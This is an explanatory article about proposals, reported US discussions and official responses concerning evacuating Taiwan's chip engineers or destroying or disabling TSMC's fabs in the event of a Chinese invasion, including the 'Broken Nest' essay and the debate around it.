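# Plans to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers or destroy its chip factories if China invades

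## Taiwan's chip factories and the ways to keep them from an invader

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23.4 million people that China claims as its territory. Its factories make most of the world's leading-edge chips (those made with the newest and densest manufacturing processes), including most of the processors that train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) accounts for almost all of that production. Since 2021, American scholars, unnamed officials and politicians have discussed what should happen to TSMC's factories and engineers if China invades. Their suggestions range from flying key engineers abroad to disabling the machines or destroying the buildings. A published idea differs from an option that officials reportedly discussed, and both differ from a contingency plan, which a government has approved and holds ready for use.

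### TSMC and its share of chipmaking

TSMC opened in 1987 as the first "pure-play" foundry, a company that makes only chips designed by other firms. This spares designers such as Nvidia and Apple from building their own fabs, the factories where chips are made on silicon wafers, which are extremely expensive. Even the fab that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden for fairly old processes costs €10 billion. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, reports that by 2024 TSMC was making 11,878 different products for 522 customers.

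TSMC had 75 percent of the pure-play foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). For the previous quarter, Counterpoint put its share at 73 percent and TrendForce put it at 72.5 percent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Both firms measure what customers pay for contract chipmaking, so TSMC's share excludes the chips a firm like Intel makes for itself and can rise when TSMC raises its prices, as it has this year. IDC (2026), which counts a wider industry that includes companies manufacturing their own designs, expected TSMC to have 44 percent in 2026.

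Leading-edge production is harder to measure because sources define it differently. The industry names its process generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though these are now more labels than measurements. TSMC (2026) counts 7 nanometres and below as advanced, and earned 77 percent of its wafer revenue from those processes in the second quarter. TrendForce counts 16 nanometres and below. On TrendForce's definition, Tung reports, TSMC was due to hold 69 percent of the combined advanced capacity of TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the end of 2025, and more than 90 percent of TSMC's total capacity was in Taiwan. Multiplying the two shares puts somewhat over 60 percent of the three makers' advanced capacity in Taiwan.

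Taiwan is usually said to make 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026) gives this figure without defining "advanced", and the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022) gave 92 percent. The figure may well have been right for the newest chips in 2022, but competitors have since caught up a little. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. It is therefore safe to say that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the 90 percent figure needs a definition of "advanced". Neither claim holds for chips in general, since Taiwan had only 19 percent of the world's total chipmaking capacity in 2022, according to a staff memo for the US House Committee on Energy and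 Commerce, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026).

Advanced chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan because TSMC develops each new process there, where it keeps nearly 7,000 research staff, and starts mass production there before copying the process abroad. Its suppliers of chemicals, parts and services have settled around the same science parks, and Tung argues that a fab without suppliers nearby costs more and is harder to run. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans a large complex there, but Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to keep about 85 percent of the company's advanced capacity in 2030 and close to 80 percent in 2036. Tung and the ministry both have an interest in presenting Taiwan as irreplaceable, but TrendForce also expects Taiwan to keep a large share, forecasting that it will hold about 56 percent of the world's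 advanced capacity in 2030, down from 68 percent in 2021.

### What a fab needs to keep running

To print a chip, machines coat a wafer in light-sensitive material, shine light onto it using a patterned plate called a photomask, etch the pattern in, and repeat the process for the next layer. There are 1,000 or more further steps, according to the House committee's memo. The Stimson Center says production runs day and night for a dozen weeks or longer, in rooms 10,000 times cleaner than an operating theatre. A working fab therefore always holds about three months of half-finished product.

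For the finest layers the light has to be extreme ultraviolet (EUV), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV lithography machines. They need ASML's spare parts and servicing, and they need people standing over them. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that such a machine might not work properly for even a day without someone managing it. Most of the other equipment is foreign too. American and Japanese firms supply over 70 percent of the world's wafer-fabrication tools, according to the House committee's memo, which adds that China cannot make enough of its own wafers, photomasks, specialty chemicals or gases. (That last judgement rests on a study from January 2021, and Beijing has been subsidising those very industries, so it may be out of date.)

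Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that a Chinese invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable. A fab "depends on the real-time connection with the outside world", he said, listing materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis, according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman*. Liu had good reason to tell Beijing that the fabs would be worthless to an occupier, but the dependencies are real. How fast production would stop is unclear, because it depends on the stocks in the warehouse and on how much a determined occupier could improvise.

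Chip factories, or fabs, need large local supplies of power and water. A large fab draws as much as 100 megawatts of power, the US International Trade Commission estimates, and uses about 2,200 gallons of water to make the circuits on a single 30-centimetre wafer. Taiwan imports almost 98 percent of its energy and has little room to store it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Chinese blockade could therefore deprive the fabs of power before any troops landed.

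A foundry also needs chip designs, which belong to its customers, many of them American. Of the foundry's dependencies, this one would probably hinder China least, because China has capable chip designers of its own. One of them, Huawei, reportedly got its Ascend 910 AI chips made at TSMC in 2024 by working around US export controls.

Much of what keeps the yield of good chips high is tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through practice and never write down, so the factories lose it when the engineers leave. TSMC had roughly 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote. Nobody has published a count of how many of them are hard to replace, and any evacuation plan would depend on that number.

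### Four forms of fab denial

Leaving any of these needs unmet can stop a fab. "Fab denial" here means making the fabs useless to an occupier by destroying them, disabling them, cutting off their supplies, or removing their staff.

Taiwan's own forces could demolish the fabs, or the United States could destroy them from the air. As a precedent for the American option, Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, cites the Royal Navy's sinking of the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in July 1940, which Britain carried out to keep its defeated ally's ships out of German hands. To be useful, a threat to destroy the fabs has to be made early, at the latest when the invasion starts. The destruction itself would come after the threat had failed. Nobody could rebuild the fabs during the war, or for a good while after. In Arizona, TSMC began installing equipment in its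 first fab in 2022 and reached volume production only in late 2024, even with an intact home base to draw on. Replacing the EUV machines would also be slow. In 2022, when TSMC was on course to own about a hundred of them, the Stimson Center put ASML's entire output at 45 to 55 a year.

Disabling the equipment would leave the buildings standing. Taiwan's government could order it, but Yadav and Reason point out that engineers on the spot could also decide to do it themselves, even against orders, since they have the access and the know-how. ASML might be able to do part of it from abroad. Kumar relates a report from May 2024 that the company can shut off its EUV machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. The timing is hard to judge, because if Taiwan acts early it cripples its own industry in a war it might have won, and if it waits too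 long Chinese troops may be inside the fab. Whether the damage is reversible depends on the method. A supplier could presumably lift a remote lock, but a ruined precision part would have to be replaced with a new one from the same few foreign firms.

Suppliers and their governments, above all those of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, would have to carry out a cut-off of supplies to the fabs. They could do so after the fabs had changed hands, with no one on the ground in Taiwan. They could also reverse the decision by resuming shipments, though a fab that had stood idle would need work to restart. Some of the legal powers already exist. Since 2020 US rules have barred any firm that uses American technology from making certain chips for some Chinese companies. But such controls don't stop every sale (a Chinese firm obtained chips from TSMC for a hypersonic missile programme in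 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service), and a cut-off would have to last for years. Yadav and Reason doubt that a coalition would keep up broad sanctions on an economy the size of China's. A ban on a few specialised products from a few firms seems easier to maintain, but governments would face the same pressure to lift it.

Evacuating staff would require the cooperation of Taiwan's government, a foreign government with aircraft or ships, TSMC, and the engineers, who might refuse to go or to leave their families. It would have to happen before the invasion or in its first phase, because a quick Chinese victory would leave no way out. Yadav and Reason suggest Japan and South Korea as destinations, but think an evacuation is unlikely. Someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance, and removing them would achieve little if specialists from Chinese chipmakers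 such as SMIC could do the same jobs. It would also reduce Taiwan's chip output during a war. In theory, evacuation is the most reversible way to keep the factories from an invader, since people can fly home, but engineers who have spent a few years in well-paid jobs abroad may not want to return.

### Deterring an invasion and limiting China's gain

People argue for fab denial for two separate purposes, often citing both together. One is to deter China's leaders from invading. The other is to limit what China gets if it invades anyway.

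Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, for instance with missiles that could sink a landing force. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by ensuring that even a successful one would do the attacker more harm than good. Despite its name, fab denial is mostly punishment. Chinese troops could still take the island, but it would be worth less with its fabs wrecked, and China's own economy would suffer more. The 2021 "broken nest" proposal, by the scholars McKinney and Harris, relies on this kind of threat. Losing the fabs would make the invasion a failure only if China were invading to get them, and Yadav and Reason think Taiwan's political importance to the Communist Party far outweighs its chips. They conclude that destroying the fabs would do little or nothing to dissuade Beijing, which leaves the second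 purpose as the only reason to do it.

The two purposes also call for different behaviour. However well the demolition would work, a threat to destroy the fabs can deter Beijing only if Beijing knows about it and believes Taipei would carry it out. Taipei would struggle to convince Beijing, because semiconductors make up about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to the German broadcaster DW. A plan meant only to limit China's gain needs no announcement. Secrecy probably helps, since a warning would give China time to plan a raid on the fabs or to stop engineers from leaving. An evacuation scheme meant only to keep expertise out of Chinese hands therefore cannot be faulted for failing to deter an invasion.

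The older idea of a "silicon shield" holds that the world's need for Taiwan's chips helps protect Taiwan from attack, because China itself would suffer if the chips stopped and other countries would have a reason to come to Taiwan's aid. The Stimson Center made the argument about China in 2022, when it estimated that TSMC supplied 70 percent of the chips that China's consumer electronics industry needed. Liu made it too, saying that China's "most advanced component supply" would suddenly disappear, "so people will think twice" (Taipei Times, 2022). US export controls have since cut Chinese buyers off from some of those advanced chips, which leaves them with less to lose.

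A threat to destroy the fabs makes explicit the loss that is supposed to deter China from invading. But it may weaken the other part of the silicon shield, US willingness to defend Taiwan, because, as Yadav and Reason observe, the United States would have less material reason to fight once the fabs were gone.

### What the evidence can show

Industry figures are good evidence of how much the world depends on Taiwan, provided one checks what total each percentage is based on, but they are not evidence of what any government intends. A journal essay shows that someone proposed an idea and how they argued for it. If the reporter and the source are reliable, anonymous reporting can show that officials discussed or rehearsed something, though outsiders can rarely tell how seriously, or whether anyone approved it. When someone speaks publicly, readers know who is speaking and what interest they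 have, as with Liu. An official denial commits a government to a position, which matters for diplomacy, but a government would issue the same denial whether or not it had a secret plan.

Much of the evidence on this subject is retellings, which are the weakest kind. McKinney and Harris published their essay in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In 2022, Harvard's Ash Center reproduced a news story whose headline attributed the idea to a "military paper". By 2026, Kumar was writing that a US Army journal "has advocated for bombing" TSMC's plants and that the United States "has considered contingency plans" to evacuate the engineers. The second phrase could describe anything from a single conversation to a finished operational order.

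## The published proposals and the arguments against them

Most of these retellings go back to one fourteen-page essay, *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris. They looked for a way to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without threatening a war between China and the United States. McKinney taught strategy at the US Air Force's university, and Harris taught political science at Colorado State University. A US Army journal published the essay, but the views were their own, not the Army's.

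### The "broken nest"

Their argument starts from a shift in the military balance. American presidents sent warships to the Taiwan Strait in 1950 and again in the 1990s, when China could do little about it. By 2021, McKinney and Harris thought, China could probably overrun the island even if the United States fought for it. Some of their evidence is thin. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. They added that a war with China would be so ruinous, even for the winner, that China had good reason to doubt the American threat to fight one.

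Not everyone accepts this starting point. Cliff (2022) said on *Broken Nest*, an Army War College podcast named after the essay, that his earlier study had found China unable to conquer Taiwan in the near term. McKinney has since moved partly towards that view. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* (2024), he called an invasion "incredibly hard", though he still thought the deterrents had decayed.

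McKinney and Harris reasoned that if force might not stop an invasion, Taiwan and its friends should ensure that even a successful one would do China more harm than good. Taiwan would buy truck-mounted missiles and sea mines, and prepare its citizens for civil disobedience and guerrilla war. The United States and its allies would plan sanctions in advance, above all on chips and chipmaking tools. Japan and other neighbours would threaten to rearm, and the United States might even hint that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris wrote that none of these punishments would be enough by itself.

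The threat to TSMC is one item in this package, though they present it as the most effective way to make Taiwan a burden to China if it conquered the island. In 2020, China made only 6 percent of the chips it used. Losing TSMC would cripple its high-tech industry during a war, and the damage would last for years afterwards. They expect this to frighten a ruling party that bases its legitimacy on growth and order. Taiwan would add to the shock by aiming missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including an SMIC plant in Shanghai.

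McKinney and Harris's essay proposes that Taiwan make the threat to destroy its fabs and carry it out itself, with the United States helping to plan. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) insists that he and Harris never meant the United States to act on its own. Kumar's statement that a US Army journal advocated "bombing" TSMC omits this.

McKinney and Harris knew that Beijing might not believe Taipei would destroy its own main industry. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, so that nobody could back out. Taiwan's leaders could also commit publicly to the plan in advance. McKinney later said that the idea came partly from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which Earth holds off alien invaders by threatening to expose both worlds to destruction. The essay doesn't explain who would confirm that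 an invasion had begun, whether a blockade would count, or how Taiwan would guard against a false alarm.

The authors cite Sweden as a precedent, since it threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded. Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau, in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (2022), point out that Hitler wanted Sweden for its ore, while China's claim to Taiwan is also ideological and historical. This weakens the parallel, because China may regard the chip factories as a bonus rather than its main reason to invade.

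Two other proposals in the essay get less attention. The first is that the United States and its allies offer refuge to Taiwan's skilled chip workers and prepare with Taipei to evacuate them rapidly. McKinney and Harris also wanted Washington to reassure China by stating plainly that it regards Taiwan's status as undetermined and has no plans to support independence. China would then have less reason to fear that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good.

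### A worked example

A small model shows how these parts fit together. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything. Suppose China attacks if

*pB* − *C* − *qD* > −*R*

Here *p* is the chance that the invasion succeeds and *B* is what China gains if it does. *C* is what China loses by fighting the war, *D* is what it also loses if Taiwan destroys its fabs, and *q* is how likely Beijing thinks Taiwan is to destroy them. *R* is what China thinks it loses by leaving Taiwan alone. The left side is the value of attacking and the right side is the value of waiting.

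Let *p* = 0.8, *B* = 100, *C* = 90 and *R* = 20. Without any threat to the fabs, attacking is worth 80 − 90 = −10 to China and waiting is worth −20, so China attacks.

Suppose Taiwan threatens to destroy the fabs, and Beijing puts the probability that it will at *q*. If losing the fabs would lower China's payoff by 30, attacking is worth −10 − 30*q*, which is worse than the −20 from not attacking once *q* exceeds one third. Taiwan can therefore deter an attack without convincing Beijing completely. But if losing the fabs would lower China's payoff by only 5, attacking is worth −15 even when the loss is certain, so China would still attack if an automatic trigger guaranteed the fabs' destruction.

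Reassurance can prevent an invasion without any threat. If it cuts *R* from 20 to 5, waiting is worth −5 to China and invading is worth −10, so China does not invade.

### Would the threat deter China?

Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, thinks that *D* is small. He replied to *Broken Nest* in the same journal and then debated McKinney and Harris on the podcast (McKinney, Harris and Chan 2022). He said that any war over Taiwan would already do China enormous economic damage, and that its leaders would worry far more about food and fuel than about chips. He also said the fighting would probably wreck TSMC's fabs anyway, because the company's headquarters is about seven miles from a likely landing area. Chan argued that Xi Jinping accepts economic pain for political ends, citing the crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring.

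Cliff also considered the loss of the fabs minor compared with the other trade China would lose in a war. He put China's exports to the United States and Japan at more than $600 billion a year and expected most of this trade to stop. Chan overstated China's self-sufficiency when he said that much of its chip supply was homegrown. McKinney replied that Chinese firms met only about 10 percent of the country's demand. That shows that losing the chips would hurt China, but not that it would hurt enough to deter China from going to war.

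The authors mainly reply that critics judge only one part of a four-part package. In the model, the chips might account for 5 and the guerrilla war, the sanctions and the rearmed neighbours for another 25. Harris added that certain destruction of the factories should frighten Beijing more than possible damage to them in the fighting. Chan considered the other parts even weaker, because China's paramilitary police have decades of practice in crushing resistance and its neighbours are already arming. He wanted the United States to threaten to destroy much of China's navy and rocket force. Harris objected that this meant threatening a third world war, and Cliff also thought it needlessly dangerous.

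Cliff's deeper objection concerns *B*. He argued that the value of formal unification is almost entirely symbolic, because China already trades with Taiwan and its people can visit, and that nobody can calculate how much Beijing would sacrifice for it. In the model, a modest error in *B* can determine whether the threat works. If *B* is 120 instead of 100, Beijing must think the destruction of the fabs is about 87 percent likely before the threat works. If *B* is 130, the threat fails even when Beijing is certain the fabs would be destroyed.

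Cliff nevertheless found the proposal "not without merit", because anything that makes an invasion more harmful to China must help to deter it. That holds only if the threat changes nothing else. Yadav and Reason suggest that Taiwan could take American advice to destroy the fabs as a hint that little help was coming. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023), argues that such talk helps Chinese propaganda and weakens Taiwan's will to resist. If lower morale raised China's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, the credibility the threat needs would double, from one third to two thirds.

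The main weakness of the threat to destroy the factories is its credibility. Yadav and Reason doubt that a government that had urged calm and confidence would destroy the core of its own economy. Beijing could also tell the Taiwanese public that it had tried to save their industry and the "separatists" had destroyed it. Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage as defeat approaches more believable. It probably is, but sabotage that Taiwan would carry out only when nearly beaten does little to prevent an invasion.

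Chan and Cliff both say that the United States already offers the reassurance McKinney and Harris recommend, so repeating it would not lower *R*. Harris told ChinaTalk that Beijing has come to suspect, not unreasonably, that American policy is shifting. If he is right, the United States has trust to rebuild, though restating its policy may not be enough.

### Do the fabs make Taiwan a prize?

Many critics took the essay to say that China wants Taiwan for its chips. Sacks replied that Beijing would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Harris said on the podcast that he and McKinney had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that China depended on TSMC, so Taiwan could threaten to cut off China's access.

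US export controls have since left China with less to lose, and McKinney and Harris worry in *Deterrence Gap* (2024) that the controls also give it a reason to invade. If China can't buy or make the chips it needs, it may decide to seize the factories, which would turn the silicon shield into a "Silicon Magnet".

In 2021 the threat was mainly meant to add to China's losses from an invasion, and by 2024 it was also meant to remove a gain China might hope for. Suppose that 15 of the 100 points in the model's *B* come from the hope of capturing working fabs. If Beijing gives up that hope, attacking is worth 0.8 × 85 − 90 = −22, and China is better off waiting. As evidence that some people in China have this hope, McKinney cites Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-linked think tank, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. One economist's speech doesn't show what Xi thinks, but it undermines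 the claim that nobody in China thinks this way.

Other writers argue that China could not run the fabs if it captured them. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls them a "hollow prize" because China could not replace the American and allied supplies they need. Sacks concludes that Washington could disable them by forbidding its companies to service them, and Mendis and Yau also prefer an embargo. McKinney answers that Chinese engineers have already got more out of older lithography machines than outsiders expected, and would probably get captured fabs to work well enough in time.

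An embargo would probably stop leading-edge production for a long time without Taiwan having to destroy anything. It is unclear what would happen after five or ten years, which matters if Beijing is willing to wait. The threat of an embargo also adds little deterrence, because China surely expects one already and has taken it into account in deciding whether to invade.

Mendis and Yau also object that Taiwan's forces would need chips to build missiles. This objection is weak for a short war, since the weapons fired in the first weeks would already exist. It is stronger for a long war, which McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to prepare for even though their automatic trigger would destroy the fabs at the start.

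McKinney's position has become more modest. *Deterrence Gap* treats "scorched tech" as an imperfect stopgap until Taiwan and the United States have better defences. By December 2024 he favoured remote disabling over demolition, after the report that ASML can shut off its machines from abroad. He argued that a remote shut-off is less likely to happen by accident, and that involving a foreign company and government makes the threat more believable. But the shut-off signal has to reach Taiwan, and China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that link the island to the internet. He conceded that the gain in deterrence is marginal and hard to measure.

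### Evacuating the engineers

McKinney said in a December 2021 podcast that Taiwan could eventually rebuild its factories, but only with the people who know how. This is the basic reason for evacuating engineers, and others have since developed the idea in more detail.

In *An Operation Paperclip for Taiwan* (RealClearPolicy, 2022), Ben Noon and Allison Schwartz propose flying "a couple of thousand engineers" to the United States. Their absence would make the captured fabs less valuable, and they would help to build an American replacement for TSMC quickly. Washington would identify the engineers in secret. Once China was clearly mobilising, which Noon and Schwartz expect about a month before an invasion, Washington would approach Taipei, gather the engineers and quietly fly them out. Noon and Schwartz admit that Taiwan would probably agree only if the United States also sent weapons and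 prepared to fight.

Josh Richards, a former Pentagon policy official, proposes a voluntary evacuation scheme in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists* (2025). He wants Washington to design it with Taipei well before a crisis. The United States, Japan, South Korea and European allies would prepare "talent safe havens" with laboratories, housing and schools, so that engineers could bring their families. TSMC's site in Arizona is one candidate. He would give the engineers leading roles there and arrange the money in advance. Richards says the plan would strengthen deterrence, but he also wants officials to draw up the list of key workers discreetly, which would hide part of the plan from Beijing.

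Both proposals use Operation Paperclip as a precedent. In that program, the United States brought more than 1,500 German scientists and engineers to America after the Second World War. Paperclip supports the claim that specialists can carry valuable know-how to a new country, since Wernher von Braun's team went on to design the Saturn V moon rocket. But Germany had already lost the war, so the scientists' departure did not harm its war effort. American troops and intelligence officers were on the ground, and no German government had to consent. Taiwan's engineers would be leaving a friendly democracy under attack, when it most needed its industry and its confidence. Richards also describes Paperclip as protecting "free peoples under siege", a description that does not fit weapons scientists from Nazi Germany.

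Paperclip also did not keep German expertise from the Soviet Union, which Richards says forcibly moved thousands of German specialists east in its own operation. China could likewise put pressure on the engineers who stayed behind. Even if an evacuation took most of the best engineers, enough might remain to keep the fabs running, though poorly.

Transporting a small group would be the easy part of an evacuation. If each employee travels in a household of three and each aircraft carries 300 people, evacuating 2,000 engineers would involve 6,000 passengers and 20 flights, fewer than one a day over a month. Evacuating all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 staff would involve 219,000 passengers and 730 flights, or about 24 a day. Yadav and Reason accordingly dismiss a full evacuation and consider only a "crucial subset".

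Under Noon and Schwartz's plan, however, the month must cover the talks with Taipei, the approach to each engineer and the family's decision, which leaves less time for the flights. China might also be bluffing. If the engineers leave and the crisis then passes, Taiwan will have damaged its own chip industry for nothing, but if they wait until an invasion is certain, the airports may be closed.

Some engineers would have parents who could not travel, some would want to stay and defend their country, and some would probably be reservists. McKinney wants Taiwan to turn more than a million former conscripts into a real reserve force, and the government would struggle to justify flying chip engineers to Arizona while it was calling up other workers.

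Choosing the engineers is also harder than Noon and Schwartz suggest. They assume that Washington can identify the people with unique practical knowledge, but the managers who work with those people are the best judges of who has it. TSMC would almost certainly have to help, and every person who helped would make the list harder to keep secret. If it leaked, Chinese agents would know whom to detain.

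A leaked evacuation plan could do harm even if it were never carried out. Noon and Schwartz acknowledge that a leak could devastate morale in Taiwan and raise doubts about American intentions. Richards's voluntary scheme reduces that risk by involving Taiwan's government early, and he insists that it would not signal abandonment. But the other 23 million people on the island would still see their allies preparing to evacuate a few thousand engineers, and many would wonder what those allies expected to happen to everyone else.

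## What was reported and said, and how Taiwan and China responded

Chinese propaganda was already exploiting that worry in December 2021, a month after *Broken Nest* appeared. Beijing also responded officially to the essay on 23 December, when the website of the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office carried an article saying that "the mainland's pursuit of cross-strait reunification is definitely not for TSMC", according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted in Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion* (2022). The article's headline, which McKinney cites, accused American scholars of inciting Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) to destroy TSMC. The tone was hostile, but Beijing had understood that the essay wanted Taiwan to do the destroying.

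*China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Robbins, 2023) describes the findings of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that tracked 2,900 suspicious social media items from Chinese actors or accounts, starting that December. The items covered several themes, but many were about TSMC, and a typical one of these read "The United States will blow up TSMC". By April 2022 other messages claimed that Washington was "hollowing out" the company and would move it to America once the seas around Taiwan became dangerous. The count doesn't show how many people believed the messages.

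One video, posted on 28 September 2022, used a machine voice over photographs to claim that US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had confirmed that America would destroy TSMC. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, whose findings are reproduced on the volunteer fact-checking site Cofacts, found no such statement and traced the rumour to the 2021 essay. Its rebuttal is dated 7 October 2022, the same day Bloomberg reported that American officials had been discussing TSMC's fate.

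### Bloomberg's report of October 2022

Bloomberg based its account of the discussions on anonymous sources familiar with the Biden administration's deliberations, and summarised it five days later in *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the administration had stepped up its contingency planning for an attack on Taiwan. Its war-gaming was "purely hypothetical" but had included the possibility of evacuating TSMC's engineers. According to the Taipei Times, officials would consider an evacuation only in the worst case.

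Destroying the fabs had much less support. Some former officials wanted Washington to tell China that the US would destroy them if China occupied the island, but Bloomberg reported that there were no current plans to consider this. The former officials presumably believed that the government hadn't already prepared to do so, though they may not have known.

Bloomberg also reported a National Security Council estimate that losing TSMC in an invasion could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion. This explains why the White House was thinking about one company's factories. The estimate covers the loss of TSMC however it happens, so it isn't a reason for or against destroying them.

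Bloomberg described officials working through possibilities, not an approved contingency plan, but other outlets soon dropped this distinction. Taiwan News wrote that an unnamed official had described an emergency White House plan to evacuate the engineers and destroy the plants. Chung's *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers* attributed the case for destruction to "some officials" without saying that they were former officials. When Taiwan's legislators questioned their government about the story, they asked about a firmer plan than Bloomberg had described.

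### Taiwan's answers

Taiwan's economics ministry replied first, saying on 8 October that stability in the Taiwan Strait was "the best supply chain investment" for the world. Officials gave more detailed answers in the legislature on 12 October, the day after TSMC's shares had their worst fall in 28 years because of new American limits on chip exports to China.

According to the Taipei Times, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said, "None of the war games we have held have included that scenario". Reporters had asked because American officials regularly observe Han Kuang, Taiwan's main annual exercise. Chung reports that when legislators asked Chiu whether such contingency plans existed, he answered, "There is no such plot."

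Chiu would have known about his own forces' war games, but not necessarily about every exercise in Washington. The United States could have drawn up a secret list of engineers, as Noon and Schwartz had proposed, without telling him, but it could hardly have agreed on an evacuation with Taiwan's government without his knowledge. If he was telling the truth, there was no joint plan in October 2022.

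Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued instead that destroying the plants would be pointless. Wen Yu-hsia, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), had asked him whether the US military planned to do so. Taiwan News reported his answer as a denial, but according to its article he declined to comment on the views of foreign media before making his argument. He said foreign suppliers such as ASML could stop production by withholding machines and parts, so a captured "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs. He called the talk of destruction "unrealistic" and the American war games "just scenarios".

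Chen also thought that moving the engineers would achieve little. He told legislators who feared that America would lure the engineers away, "TSMC is about a whole system, and you cannot simply relocate it." According to Robbins, TSMC officials similarly told Bloomberg that nobody could control the firm by force.

McKinney later complained that such assurances "functioned almost as invitations to take TSMC", because they promised Beijing intact buildings. This seems unfair to Chen, who was telling Beijing that the buildings would be worthless to it. He also had to calm a Taiwanese audience, which an explicit threat to destroy the country's biggest company would not have done.

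His answers did not stop the rumours. Before the local elections of November 2022, Doublethink Lab found posts about a plane taking TSMC to the United States and about the DPP selling the company to the Americans. The DPP did badly in those elections, though Robbins acknowledges that this may have had nothing to do with chips.

### Robert O'Brien's remarks

Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's national security adviser until January 2021, was the first prominent American to talk this way on the record. At a Richard Nixon Foundation summit on 10 November 2022, he said that China would gain an OPEC-like monopoly if it took the factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow". Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* presented his remarks as support for the reports about American planning. Hioe (2022), a commentator on Taiwanese politics, pointed out that O'Brien no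 longer held office and could not speak for the United States.

O'Brien went further in March 2023, in an interview for a security forum in Doha. He said the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He compared the choice to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which Kumar later cited too. When the interviewer asked whether the plants would be gone, O'Brien replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

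Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) acknowledges that O'Brien never said a plan existed. The interviewer suspected that O'Brien would probably know of one because of his former security clearance, but this inference is weak. O'Brien had left government before *Broken Nest* appeared and before the planning that Bloomberg described, and he would have had no right to reveal a secret plan on a conference stage. His remarks are good evidence of what one experienced Republican expected an American president to do.

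He later softened them. He clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC, according to the Taiwanese column *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* ("Would America or the Communist Party destroy TSMC in wartime?", 蕃新聞, 2026).

In February 2023, Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In March, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States was "covertly formulating" such a plan while claiming to want peace. When President Tsai Ing-wen gave O'Brien an award, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the DPP had been "selling Taiwan away". Although official, these accusations came from a rival government and are poor evidence of what Washington had decided.

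### Seth Moulton at the Milken Institute

On 2 May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, spoke on a panel about US-China competition at the Milken Institute, a think tank in California. Sheryl WuDunn moderated, and the other speakers were Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, the congressman Michael McCaul, the historian Chris Miller and Australia's ambassador, Kevin Rudd. Moulton sat on the House Armed Services Committee and the select committee on China. Unlike O'Brien, he held office, but in Congress, which does not make war plans.

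The Taipei Times reconstructed the exchange from the full video. The host asked what American chip policy could do to discourage a Chinese attack. Moulton said "one of the interesting ideas" in circulation was to tell the Chinese plainly that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". He said he was mentioning it "not because that's necessarily the best strategy, but because it's an example", and added that the Taiwanese disliked it.

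Flournoy called it "a terrible idea" and said it would cost the global economy $2 trillion within the first year and bring manufacturing around the world to a standstill. McKinney, who cites the recording, and The Washington Times (2023) both attribute the figure to her. A report by the Taiwanese broadcaster FTV gave the figure after a passage on Moulton's views without naming Flournoy, so it is easy to attribute to him by mistake.

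Moulton answered twice that he was not promoting the idea. He said these were "some of the things that are actually actively being debated among US policymakers". He also argued that the United States could face economic damage on the same scale if China seized TSMC. He does not propose evacuating engineers in any of these accounts.

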